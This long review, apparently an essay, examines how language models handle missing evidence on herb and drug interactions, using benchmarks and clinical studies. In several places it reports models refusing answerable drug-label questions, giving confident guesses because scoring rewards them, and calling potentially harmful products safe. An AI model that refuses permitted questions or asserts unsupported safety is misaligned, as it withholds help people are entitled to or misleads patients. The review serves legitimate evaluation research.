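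There is some evidence that rewards affect guessing as the argument predicts. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding either a correct answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty. The model had rarely abstained before, but afterward it abstained on 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual trivia, and 28% of those in GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

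Telling an already trained model how it will be scored works less well. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of the argument published in *Nature*, includes a trial of four leading models with the target stated in the question. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) summarizes the trial. The models abstained more often as the target rose, but at targets of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by abstaining from every question.

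Moon repeated the experiment with 12 versions of small open models and found that abstention depended on the prompt's wording and hardly at all on the target. With a target of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised that to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

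Training didn't fully solve this. Moon trained one of the models to answer or abstain according to the target, and at a target of 75% it abstained on 99% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" made it answer more than 90% of them.

Given these results, a high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model knows its limits. In *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026), one small model chose "Cannot be determined" for 86.5% of the questions in a science test where that option was never correct, and its accuracy fell by 49 points. The results don't refute Kalai and colleagues, whose argument is mainly about what developers reward during training and evaluation. Moon's models were also far smaller than the leading ones.

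### Questions that nobody can answer

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the 2025 paper, says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real-world questions are "inherently unanswerable", but that models can abstain from answering them.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models decline to give a definitive answer when a question doesn't allow one. Its 20 sets of questions included more than 35,000 of this kind. Some rested on a false premise or asked for an opinion. Others lacked a detail that the user could supply, such as how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight is missing. Others had no known answer, so more detail from the user wouldn't help. A question about an untested herb belongs in this last group.

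The models also handled this group best. Their performance was close to perfect on one set of "known unknowns", but they almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing patient details. The good result may not carry over to herbs, because many classic unanswerable questions look unanswerable, while a question about an untested herb looks exactly like one about aspirin.

The scoring was also lenient for this purpose, because Kirichenko and colleagues counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or added caveats. "There are no known interactions, but check with your doctor" might therefore count as abstaining. Another AI model scored the responses, and its scores matched people's on 88% of a sample. Its instructions, which *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reprints, include a label showing whether abstention was the right response, which could influence its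 scores.

The benchmark's best-known finding comes from comparing two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. The working often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar result for unsolvable problems, where the models had internal signs that a problem couldn't be solved but their answers didn't mention this. In both cases, the working would have informed the user better than the answer did.

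All the models in the original test, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now out of date, and researchers have since trained models to do better. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a small model trained to abstain and then explain what is missing. In one medical example, other models filled in details missing from the question and chose a diagnosis, while Abstain-R1 pointed out the gap. That is the right response when a patient can supply the missing detail, but a patient can't supply a study of an herb that no one has tested.

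### A medical verifier that can answer "unknown"

Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from each of two medical sets, MedReason and MedQA. The models judged every option separately as true or false, or declined by answering "unknown".

The models rarely chose the third option, "unknown", when they relied on what they had learned in training. GPT-5.5 chose it for 2.1% of options on MedReason and 0.6% on MedQA, while DeepSeek-R1 chose it for 0.3% on MedReason and never on MedQA. When the models had to judge from a written chain of reasoning based on a checked medical database, they answered "unknown" for more than 3% of the MedReason options, and their remaining answers were more accurate. GPT-5.5's confidence was moderately useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one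 of each, its confidence was higher for the correct answer about 69% of the time.

The researchers then used "unknown" as a signal to look something up. The model wrote out its reasoning and used it to judge each option. If it marked any option "unknown", it fetched definitions from SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary of medical terms, and judged all the options for that question again. GPT-5.5's accuracy on individual MedReason options rose from 92.0% to 96.2%, and the share it marked "unknown" fell from 2.4% to 0.5%.

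The size of the gain is doubtful. GPT-5.5 first marked 95 options as unknown, so it should have reconsidered at most 95 questions, and 31 of those options were still wrong afterward. Yet the reported share of questions answered correctly rose by 9.6 percentage points, or 96 questions.

The design also limits what the study can show about missing research. Every question had a known answer, so nearly every "unknown" reflected a gap in the model's knowledge, and the researchers could reasonably count fewer "unknown" answers as progress. For an untested herb, "unknown" would be the correct answer, and a system built to eliminate it would give worse answers. Dictionary definitions of the herb and the medicine can't show whether anyone has tested them together.

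The instructions add to the risk because they required the model to treat its written reasoning as complete knowledge and to mark an option false if the reasoning contradicted it or didn't support it. This is the closed-world assumption, which suits a complete list such as a railway timetable. If the statement is "this herb interacts with warfarin" and the reasoning never mentions the herb, a model following those instructions could answer "false", which a user would read as "no interaction".

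A verifier that searches for evidence has a better chance of showing how much exists. The one in *MedSNIP* (2026) can answer true or false, or abstain. If it abstains or its confidence is too low, it searches again, for up to five rounds, and it is instructed to prefer abstaining to giving an unsupported verdict. Five empty searches are some evidence that no study exists, if the sources searched would have included one. The next section covers how well models interpret an incomplete record.

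### Training confidence to follow the evidence

Li and colleagues trained models to detect when the decisive piece of evidence is missing. They gave a model the same question with different amounts of information, sampled ten answers each time, and trained it to predict, before answering, the share that were correct. Across four models and three sets of questions, the training reduced the Brier score by 20% to 60% compared with the same models' untrained token probabilities.

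In one case, a two-day-old boy had a swollen abdomen. Given only the history, Qwen3.5-9B correctly diagnosed Hirschsprung disease in two of ten attempts. Before training, its confidence that it had enough information was 96%. After training, its confidence was 50%, which was still too high. The trained model's confidence rose to 97% only when it also had the biopsy result that confirmed the diagnosis.

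The training also taught models not to confuse more text with more evidence. Some questions required three linked facts. Given only the first two, Qwen3.5-9B answered correctly 6% of the time, but its confidence was 71% before training and 16% after. The result before training suggests that a chatbot could be overconfident about a herb if a search returned many pages on the plant's history and traditional uses but no test of it alongside the medicine.

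This method trains a model's confidence to match how often it gets the known answer right, so it can't be applied directly to "is it safe?" when nobody knows the answer. But the question "has anyone tested these two together?" has an answer even for an obscure herb. Researchers could check the model's answers to that question against a thorough literature search and train its confidence on the results. The model would then be calibrated about whether evidence exists, and a user could see that confidence figure next to any estimate of risk.

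*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) already gives credit for part of this. A general hedge such as "please consult a doctor" earns 2 points out of 5. For full marks, a response must separate established conclusions from unresolved ones and explain the source of any important uncertainty. Where relevant, it must also suggest a way to reduce that uncertainty or explain why nobody can currently resolve it. For an untested herb, the response would explain that no one has done the study.

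## Can models tell a silent record from a negative finding?

A chatbot that looks up the herb and the medicine may find a study in which volunteers took both and nothing changed, which is a negative finding. Or it may find a list of the herb's interactions that doesn't include the medicine, which is a silent record.

Tests of whether models notice the difference seem to give conflicting results. In one test, models correctly declined to answer 97% of the time when a drug label lacked the information. In another, models had to infer that a record was incomplete, and did so between 0% and 28% of the time.

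### The same facts in a complete and a partial record

The lower figures come from CROWN-QA, a test in *When Absence Is Evidence* by Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026). Most of the test consists of matched pairs, which keep the question and facts the same and change only the description of the source.

One pair of questions is about whether an invented conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both versions list the same three titles, and none contains the phrase. In one version the titles come from the conference's "master index", so the right answer is "no". In the other they come from a "highlights digest", which would leave out many papers, so the right answer is "unknown".

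A record also has to cover everything the question asks about. A complete index of a conference's main-track papers can't establish whether any paper at the conference used a phrase. If S(q) is the scope of the question and S(E) is the scope of the evidence, "no" is correct only when the evidence is complete for S(E) and S(q) ⊆ S(E). This rule applies the closed-world assumption to one question at a time, and only where the record justifies it.

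Min and colleagues measure two errors:

Over-closure rate = P(model answers "no" | the right answer is "unknown")

Under-closure rate = P(model answers "unknown" | the right answer is "no")

A model could reduce either rate to zero by always giving the same answer, so the researchers also count the pairs in which it answers both versions correctly.

The test has 5,000 synthetic items, in 2,500 pairs, on student records, grant eligibility, medical contraindications, legal rules and catalogs. Another 1,599 items use real conference proceedings and drug labels. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B, which are all small by current standards, so the error rates may not apply to leading chatbots.

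With a plain prompt, the over-closure rates on the synthetic items were 37% for Qwen, 41% for Haiku and 76% for Gemma. Under-closure was lower for all three, at 22%, 12% and 1%. Haiku did best on the pairs but got both versions right in only 48% of them.

The models had more trouble with partial records than with complete records that had the wrong scope. When one version of a record was complete and the other partial, Qwen answered "no" to both in 57% of pairs, Haiku in 68% and Gemma in 98%. When the second version was complete but too narrow in scope, the rates were 15%, 13% and 54%, respectively.

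The models' success also depended on how the record conveyed its coverage. Some records stated outright whether they were complete, some paraphrased this, and some only implied it through the type of source. In the last group, four source names, such as "system of record" and "canonical register", implied that the record was complete, and four others, such as "update bulletin" and "briefing summary", implied that it was partial. Under the four main prompts, the models correctly judged 82% to 100% of the complete records in this group, but only 0% to 28% of the partial ones.

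The researchers set the right answers when they built the items, without surveying readers, and some people might disagree with a few of them. For example, an "activity feed" could in principle record everything. But a highlights digest plainly doesn't, and Gemma treated every digest as complete when given the plain prompt.

Drug references often leave their coverage implied, so this result is the most relevant one for interactions. Suppose 1,000 sources don't list a given pair. Only 100 are complete enough to justify a "no", and the other 900 are partial but only imply it. At the rates Haiku achieved with the most successful of the four main prompts, it would answer "no" for about 93 of the complete sources and about 700 of the partial ones. Only 12% of its "no" answers would be justified, compared with 10% if it answered "no" every time.

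### Why a more cautious prompt doesn't fix it

Min and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of telling the model the rule, both alone and in combination with other instructions. They also tried a form, called a certificate, in which the model describes the scope of the question and the record before judging.

| Prompt | Qwen: over / under | Haiku: over / under | Gemma: over / under |
|---|---|---|---|
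| Plain | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| Rule stated | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| Rule, with "unknown" if in doubt | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
| Rule, with a second check | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |
| Certificate | 20% / 14% | 13% / 11% | 56% / 2% |

*Over-closure and under-closure rates on the synthetic items, from Min and colleagues.*

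Stating the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning helped. The share of pairs each model got fully right rose from 43% to 68% for Qwen, from 48% to 80% for Haiku and from 23% to 71% for Gemma. Telling models to answer "unknown" if in doubt was less useful. Compared with the rule alone, it halved Qwen's over-closure but more than doubled its under-closure. A second check pushed Qwen further toward "unknown" and Gemma further toward "no".

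Qwen's results on the implied records, in the table below, show why. If a model ignored the description of the source, its two percentages would add up to 100 however often it answered "unknown", so only the amount above 100 reflects any ability to tell the records apart.

| Prompt | Complete records judged correctly | Partial records judged correctly | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86.5% | 24.7% | 111.2 |
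| Rule stated | 89.7% | 19.9% | 109.6 |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 91.7% | 16.0% | 107.7 |
| Rule, with "unknown" if in doubt | 72.1% | 36.2% | 108.3 |
| Rule, with a second check | 53.8% | 57.7% | 111.5 |

The second check nearly tripled the share of partial records that Qwen recognized, compared with the rule alone. But Qwen lost almost as many correct answers on complete records as it gained on partial ones, so the sum hardly changed. No model scored above 118 with any prompt. Telling a model to be careful makes it answer "unknown" more readily, but doesn't teach it that a bulletin leaves things out.

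Almost all of the real improvement came from records that described their coverage in words. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models got both versions right in 95% to 100% of pairs when the record stated or paraphrased its coverage, but in only 6% to 15% when the record implied it.

In its certificate, each model had to write down what the question covered, what the record covered and how completely, and whether the record covered the whole question. A script then assigned each wrong answer to the first field that contained an error. The first error was in the description of the record for 50% of Qwen's wrong answers, 45% of Haiku's and 72% of Gemma's. Misreading the question accounted for about a quarter of each model's wrong answers. Haiku described both scopes correctly but then drew the wrong conclusion in 31% of its errors, while Gemma did so in only about 19 of 1,438.

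This evidence is indirect, because a model's written description may not reflect how it reached its judgment, and a script can reject a correct description that is worded unusually. But it fits the other results. A developer might gain more by attaching to each source a plain statement of what it covers than by telling the model to be cautious. FDA's Paxlovid table carries such a statement, but a retrieval system that fetched only the table's rows would miss it.

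The wording of the statement would matter too. In another set of items, the text mentioned a complete source but didn't establish that it showed everything in that source. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models got both versions right in 33% to 76% of these pairs. If a chatbot's search returned a page with a few entries from "the complete interaction database", the model could likewise mistake them for the whole database.

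### How the drug-label results differ

The real drug labels come from DailyMed, a public website run by the US National Library of Medicine. Each question asks whether the Warnings and Precautions section of a label contains an exact phrase, such as "Impaired Renal Function" for the drug atropine. The researchers showed the models one of three extracts, none of which contained the phrase:

- the full section, which justifies a "no"
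- a single subsection, such as the one on raised blood pressure, which doesn't
- the Highlights, a summary at the front of the label, which includes a statement that it leaves out some of the information needed to use the drug.

| Model and prompt | Full section: answered "no" | One subsection: answered "unknown" | Highlights: answered "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain | 25% | 100% | 100% |
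| Haiku, plain | 87% | 41% | 19% |
| Gemma, plain | 99% | 11% | 99% |
| Qwen, rule and reasoning | 95% | 100% | 97% |
| Haiku, rule and reasoning | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Gemma, rule and reasoning | 98% | 100% | 100% |

*Percentage of correct answers, from Min and colleagues.*

With the plain prompt, the three models failed in different ways. Qwen had leaned toward "no" on the synthetic items, but here it answered "unknown" for three-quarters of the complete sections. When the prompt stated the rule without asking for reasoning, Qwen did worse, accepting only 9% of these sections. Gemma usually mistook one subsection for the whole section, while Haiku usually ignored the statement in the Highlights. The same model can therefore give false reassurance with one kind of document and needless warnings with another.

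With the rules-and-reasoning prompt, the models answered nearly all the drug-label items correctly, probably because a label's numbered headings show where each section begins and ends, and its Highlights state that they are incomplete. The partial lists of titles from conference proceedings carried no such statement, and with the same prompt Qwen recognized 67% of them as partial, Haiku 28% and Gemma 3%. Many supplement pages lack both a disclaimer and headings as regular as a drug label's.

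Even a correct "no" on these items means only that a certain phrase does not appear in a certain section of the drug's label. Atropine's label could still describe the risk for people with kidney disease in other words or in another section, and a risk that nobody has studied would not appear in it.

### Studies that found no difference and studies that never measured it

CROWN-QA gives a model lists of facts. To judge an interaction, a model may instead have to read studies and decide whether they found no effect, were too weak to detect one, or never measured the outcome.

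In May 2025, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, introduced a test called MedEvidence that has a separate answer for each of these cases. They wrote 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an international non-profit whose volunteers gather and assess the studies on a medical question. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. The model reads the studies that the reviewers used and chooses one of five answers. Apart from "higher" and "lower", these are:

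- "No difference": the reviewers stated that there was no difference, or no significant difference.
- "Uncertain effect": the reviewers analyzed the data but were too unsure to draw a conclusion.
- "Insufficient data": the reviewers stated that no study had enough data to analyze, or any at all.

An untested herb belongs under "insufficient data", and one with a single tiny trial might belong under "uncertain effect". Both labels describe a lack of evidence, and only "no difference" comes close to a negative finding.

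The researchers tested 24 models. The best, DeepSeek V3, got 62% of the questions right, and GPT-4.1 got 60%. Models were most often right when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower", slightly less often when it was "no difference" or "insufficient data", and least often when it was "uncertain effect", on which every model did poorly. Llama 3.3 70B got the largest share of "higher" and "lower" questions right, but its poor results on "no difference" and "insufficient data" lowered its overall accuracy.

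Polzak and colleagues consistently found that models with at least 40% accuracy rarely chose "uncertain effect" and confused it with "no difference". Treating "no known interaction" as "safe" is a similar mistake.

One question was whether daily COVID-19 testing of pupils' and staff's contacts led to a different number of infections of any kind than ten days of isolation. The Cochrane reviewers judged the effect uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. All 24 models got this wrong. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", citing a result for symptomatic infections compatible with anything from 25% fewer cases to 22% more.

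Most models also failed to notice that an outcome had not been measured. One question asked how computerized brain training affects quality of life, but none of the three studies supplied had measured quality of life. Only three of the 24 models answered "insufficient data". One of them, DeepSeek V3, explained that the studies reported on thinking and movement instead. A chatbot could make the same mistake with a herb by treating a trial in which the herb was well tolerated as evidence that it is safe with a medicine none of the volunteers were taking.

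The "no difference" label is also a problem, because it includes results that reviewers described as "no significant difference". Altman and Bland pointed out that such a result may only mean that the trials were too small. One MedEvidence question asks whether closing a small hole in the heart with a device prevents more strokes than medicine does. The benchmark's answer, from a 2015 review, is "no difference". DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect" because one of the three trials had found a benefit in some of its analyses. The researchers marked this answer wrong and described it as overthinking. But the model's doubt was better founded than the benchmark's answer, since two new trials and a longer follow-up of one of the original three found in 2017 that closure did reduce strokes.

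Accuracy also rose steadily with the certainty of the evidence, from very low to high on the GRADE scale. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scientific skepticism toward weak findings. That may be right, but the trend partly reflects the models' poor results on questions where the correct answer is "uncertain effect". Reviewers tend to give that answer when certainty is very low, so a model that rarely gives it will do badly on low-certainty questions even if it reads every study carefully.

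A second finding needs similar caution. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all the studies agreed with the review's conclusion and 41% of the time when none did. But the researchers used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide which studies agreed, so questions that were easy for the model were more likely to be counted as having full agreement.

A more detailed prompt told models to note each study's design and size and to grade its strength. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%.

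### Later models

The MedEvidence models are now well out of date. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (September 2025) tested GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 classified the quality of evidence correctly 39% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini 32%. The paper also reports an F1 score of 0.33 out of 1 for the answer "No Evidence". F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The paper attributes the pattern of errors to a tendency to give confident, plausible answers.

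*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, November 2026) tested four models that anyone can download and run, using 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. The models had to find the studies themselves by searching two databases of medical papers. Average scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.90 out of 1, but the models could find the reviews and read their conclusions. When Gumus hid the reviews and anything published after the reviewers ran their search, scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.57. A model answering a question about an untested herb usually has no such review to find.

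When the reviews were available, the most common fault was wording that didn't match the certainty of the evidence. The scoring rules required a plain statement for high certainty, "probably" for moderate, "may" for low and "very uncertain" for very low. Between 19% and 33% of answers broke this rule, depending on the model, and 78% of those were worded too strongly. Gumus drafted the scoring rules alone, and physicians are still reviewing them. Only one of the 65 questions had "insufficient" as its answer, so the test shows that newer models overstate weak evidence but shows little about how they treat missing evidence.

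The problem may lie partly in how models express what they have learned. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that researchers could recover the strength of evidence from a model's internal activity but not from the grade the model stated. However, when labeling whether claims are true, the paper classifies trials that found no effect as "uncertain", because their results have no clear opposite to use as the false version. Those labels would not teach a model to distinguish a careful negative trial from an open question.

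### When any evidence drives out doubt

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) used MedEvidence to test how models respond to absurd evidence. They kept 203 questions with clear answers and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the studies, with an unrelated medicine, an everyday object, a poison or an invented word such as "blirbex". They gave the altered material to nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

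Without studies, the models often answered "uncertain" about the altered treatments. With the studies, they answered much as they did for the real treatments. Asking them to be skeptical made little difference. Even then, each model's rate of "uncertain" answers was, on average, at most 13 percentage points higher for altered treatments than for real ones. In one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, adding studies cut the probability of "uncertain" to almost zero before the model generated any text.

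The experiment is only limited evidence of how models handle silent records. Mo and colleagues excluded every question whose original answer was "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data", and their "uncertain" option covered both weak evidence and no evidence. The altered studies also reported clear results, so a model that accepted a trial of "blirbex" was doing what a reader with no other information might do, though accepting a trial of mustard gas is harder to defend.

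When the models had no studies, they expressed uncertainty less often in free text than when "uncertain" was a listed option. People who ask a chatbot about a herb don't give it a list of options, so multiple-choice tests may overestimate how often models express uncertainty in conversation.

### Why models do so well on unanswerable label questions

The 97% figure comes from *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test that researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and the FDA built from 700 prescription drug labels. Of its 17,223 questions, 3,935 are about something the label doesn't contain. To write these, the researchers inserted a medical term into a standard question and used a text search to confirm that the term appeared nowhere in the label. For example, one question is about how to monitor BNP, a blood marker of heart strain, in people taking New Day, an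 emergency contraceptive.

Ten models read the full labels, with instructions to reply "NOT_ANSWERABLE" if the answer wasn't there. On average, they gave that reply to 96.6% of the unanswerable questions. But they also gave it to 17.4% of the questions that one section of the label answered, and 28.2% of those that required two sections.

| Model | Refused unanswerable questions | Refused answerable questions (one section) | Refused answerable questions (two sections) |
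|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.4% | 11.1% | 17.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 13.3% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.7% | 20.7% | 36.6% |
| Average of ten models | 96.6% | 17.4% | 28.2% |

*From Xiong and colleagues.*

Claude Opus refused the fewest answerable questions but answered 23% of the unanswerable ones. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, had the best overall balance, so larger models aren't always better at recognizing missing information.

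Based on the averages, each model answered "NOT_ANSWERABLE" correctly about 3,800 times and incorrectly about 2,700 times. So when a model reported that the label didn't contain the answer, it was wrong about 41% of the time. That share depends on the mix of questions, but a reply such as "the label doesn't mention this herb" could mean that the model overlooked the passage.

Long labels probably contribute to these errors. The average label was about 7,700 tokens, and accuracy fell as labels got longer. When Xiong and colleagues supplied only the passages needed for questions about one section, average accuracy rose from 53% to about 79%. However, that prompt also left out the instruction to refuse, which may explain some of the gain.

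FDARxBench mainly tests whether a model can detect that information is missing. It doesn't test whether the model can interpret the gap, because "NOT_ANSWERABLE" is always right when the term is absent. In CROWN-QA the information is always missing, and the model has to decide whether that justifies a "no". The high score on FDARxBench is therefore compatible with the low scores on CROWN-QA, because models can be good at detecting missing information but poor at interpreting its absence.

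The question's form probably also matters. A model can't answer "how should doctors monitor BNP?" with "no", so if it finds nothing, it must either refuse or invent something. The questions in CROWN-QA are yes-or-no, so "no" is always available and sounds natural. The option to answer "unknown" can't explain the gap, since the models had it in both tests.

The question "Does this herb interact with my medicine?" resembles the CROWN-QA items that were hardest for models, because it is a yes-or-no question and the sources that might answer it rarely specify what they cover. Even a justified "no" would mean only that the source lists no interaction, not that none exists.

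Asking "which study tested these two together, and what did it find?" might work better than a yes-or-no question, because a model that finds no study can't just answer "no". But Claude Opus's answers to unanswerable questions show that a model might make up a study instead.

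## What do chatbots say about real combinations of medicines and supplements?

Chatbots usually answer questions about herbs in a few paragraphs of prose, so researchers have to decide whether each answer amounts to "safe", "harmful" or "nobody knows". Only one of the research teams covered here treated "unknown" as a possible correct answer. All the teams tested models that developers have since replaced, so the error rates are out of date, but how each team handled missing data still determines what its results can show.

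### Kidney disease and "unknown toxicity"

In the spring of 2023, Sheikh and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic asked ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 whether each of 124 common non-prescription products was safe for people with kidney disease. Sixty-eight were supplements, and the rest were remedies for pain, colds, stomach trouble and skin conditions. The researchers sorted both the chatbots' answers and the entries in Micromedex, a commercial drug reference, into "generally safe", "potentially harmful" and "unknown toxicity". These questions are about a product and a disease rather than two substances, but missing data cause the same difficulty.

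ChatGPT-3.5 agreed with Micromedex on 64.5% of the products and ChatGPT-4 on 81.4%. ChatGPT-3.5 put 24 products under "unknown toxicity", about four in five of them supplements. "Unknown" is the right answer where data really are limited, but Aydin, Karabacak and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the potential and pitfalls of large language models*, treat it as a weakness. They write that both models struggled with supplements and often defaulted to "unknown toxicity" because of limited data. The study's counts show how often the data really were limited.

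| ChatGPT's answer | Micromedex: generally safe (85) | Micromedex: potentially harmful (35) | Micromedex: unknown (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5: safe | 68 | 21 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-3.5: harmful | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-3.5: unknown | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-4: safe | 74 | 8 | unclear |
| ChatGPT-4: harmful | 4 | 26 | unclear |
| ChatGPT-4: unknown | 7 | 1 | unclear |

*Number of products. The last column comes from subtracting the other two from the published totals.*

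ChatGPT-3.5 answered "unknown" for 24 products. By Micromedex's ratings, that answer was right for four, too cautious for 14, and missed a known risk for six. The four correct answers covered every product that Micromedex couldn't rate, but four is a very small sample. A model that wrongly called half of all such products safe would still have a 6% chance of getting all four right. The published counts for ChatGPT-4 imply five "unknown" answers for those same four products, so at least one count must be wrong.

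ChatGPT-3.5's more dangerous mistake was calling 21 of the 35 potentially harmful products safe. Of all the products it called safe, 24% were potentially harmful, compared with 25% of those it called unknown, so a kidney patient had no more reason to trust one label than the other. Only 10% of the products ChatGPT-4 called safe were potentially harmful, mainly because it recognized 26 of the 35, while ChatGPT-3.5 recognized eight. These errors differ from calling an unstudied product safe, because the reference listed a risk and the model missed it, as ChatGPT did with Paxlovid and verapamil.

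The study could hardly have detected the second kind of failure, because the researchers excluded products with "scarce or ambiguous information" about their safety in kidney disease. This made the answers easier to compare with Micromedex, but it also removed most of the products for which "unknown" would have been correct. The researchers don't explain how they classified a Micromedex entry that didn't mention the kidneys. If they counted it as "generally safe", some of the 14 ChatGPT-3.5 answers counted as overcautious may have described the evidence better than the researchers' classification did.

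The agreement beyond chance was also weaker than the paper reports. It gives kappa values of 0.62 for ChatGPT-3.5 ("substantial") and 0.83 for ChatGPT-4 ("near-perfect"). But Micromedex and both models rated most products safe, so each model would have agreed with Micromedex on about 52% of products by chance. Kappa for ChatGPT-3.5 is therefore (0.645 − 0.523) / (1 − 0.523), or about 0.26. For ChatGPT-4 it is about 0.61.

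### When graders count doubt as a mistake

In another early test, Hsu, Hsu and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5 in Chinese about taking aspirin with eight herbs used in Chinese medicine (*Examining Real-World Medication Consultations and Drug-Herb Interactions*, 2023). Pharmacists at a hospital in Taiwan judged four of the eight answers inappropriate, rating one incorrect, two not detailed enough and one "neutral and not useful".

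The pharmacists considered the answer about astragalus too neutral, citing a Chinese hospital study suggesting that astragalus injections given with aspirin could increase the risk of bleeding. An injection bypasses the gut, so the study is weak evidence about astragalus taken by mouth. A good answer would have mentioned the study, but a neutral conclusion may have been accurate.

The grading of the answers about other herbs was also uncertain. The pharmacists advised against combining hawthorn with aspirin partly because traditional Chinese medicine holds that hawthorn promotes blood circulation. For the question about safflower, the English version of the paper discusses saffron, an unrelated plant, possibly because of a translation error. The two reviewers initially disagreed about three of the eight answers, compared with 10 of 80 answers to ordinary medication questions. The researchers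 suggest that pharmacists trained mainly in Western medicine may be more easily swayed by ChatGPT's answers about Chinese herbs.

Those 80 questions came from the hospital's records, half from patients and half from health professionals. The pharmacists judged ChatGPT's answers appropriate for 31 of the 40 patient questions (78%) and 20 of the 40 professional ones (50%). Of the 29 inappropriate answers, 12 were wrong, 5 lacked detail and 12 were neutral and unhelpful. Hsu and colleagues did not record whether the evidence supported firmer answers than the neutral ones. Some of these may have been evasive, while others may have correctly reflected a lack of data.

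One of the wrong answers was that the antibiotic ceftriaxone doesn't interact with calcium gluconate when both are given into a vein. Doctors have to avoid this combination in some patients because the two can form solid particles. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT's training data contained nothing on whether the two were compatible, in which case it gave a definite "no interaction" without any information about the pair.

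### A system built on 26 herb monographs

Retrieval should help with errors like that one. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's About Herbs database has 317 entries on herbs, vitamins and minerals. *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model* (Hou, Gubili and colleagues, 2026) describes AboutHerbsAI, a system that answers health professionals' questions from 26 of these entries.

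The researchers wrote five common questions about using supplements during cancer care, including one about interactions with medicines. They asked AboutHerbsAI and nine general-purpose models all five questions about each of the 26 substances, which produced 1,300 answers. Three reviewers judged whether each answer was correct, complete and concise, without knowing which model had written it.

| | AboutHerbsAI | Best general model | Other general models |
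|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 of 26 | 16 of 26 | 7 to 16 of 26 |
| Complete | 22 of 26 | 23 of 26 | 0 to 23 of 26 |
| Concise | 26 of 26 | 17 of 26 | 0 to 8 of 26 |

*Results from Hou and colleagues. Different general models did best on different measures.*

The gain in correctness was large and statistically significant. But the general models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta offered in April 2025, were already aging, and their results were strange. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest, tied for the most correct answers and for the most complete answers. The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three Llama models gave a complete answer in at most one of 26 cases. These models are unlikely to have contained so much less information about turmeric or vitamin D, so the settings or the length of the answers may have affected the scores.

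It is unclear how AboutHerbsAI answers when a monograph doesn't address the question, because the published results don't report those cases separately. The researchers chose the 26 substances for their extensive clinical data. They did not test the other 291 entries or any herb missing from the database.

The monograph on a well-studied supplement such as turmeric may cover dozens of trials and still contain nothing about a cancer drug approved last year. If a doctor asked about that drug, AboutHerbsAI could say that the monograph doesn't mention it or that there is no known interaction. The scoring doesn't clearly favor the first answer. Reviewers marked an answer incorrect if it contained false information, and "no known interaction" might be literally true. They marked an answer as not concise if it included anything irrelevant, so a reviewer who considered a note about missing studies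 irrelevant could have marked the answer down for it.

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't go beyond its database, which may not yet include newer evidence. They also plan a version for patients, who are less likely than oncologists to know how much a monograph covers.

### Non-prescription medicines in pregnancy

Data on medicines in pregnancy are also scarce, because researchers have long excluded pregnant women from most trials. Cornelison, Axon and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of ChatGPT-3.5*, started with 100 products that US pharmacists often recommend. They removed 13 that weren't drugs or that had no pregnancy information in UpToDate, the clinical reference they used as the answer key. For each of the remaining 87, they told ChatGPT-3.5 that they were a healthcare professional and asked whether the medicine was safe to take in pregnancy.

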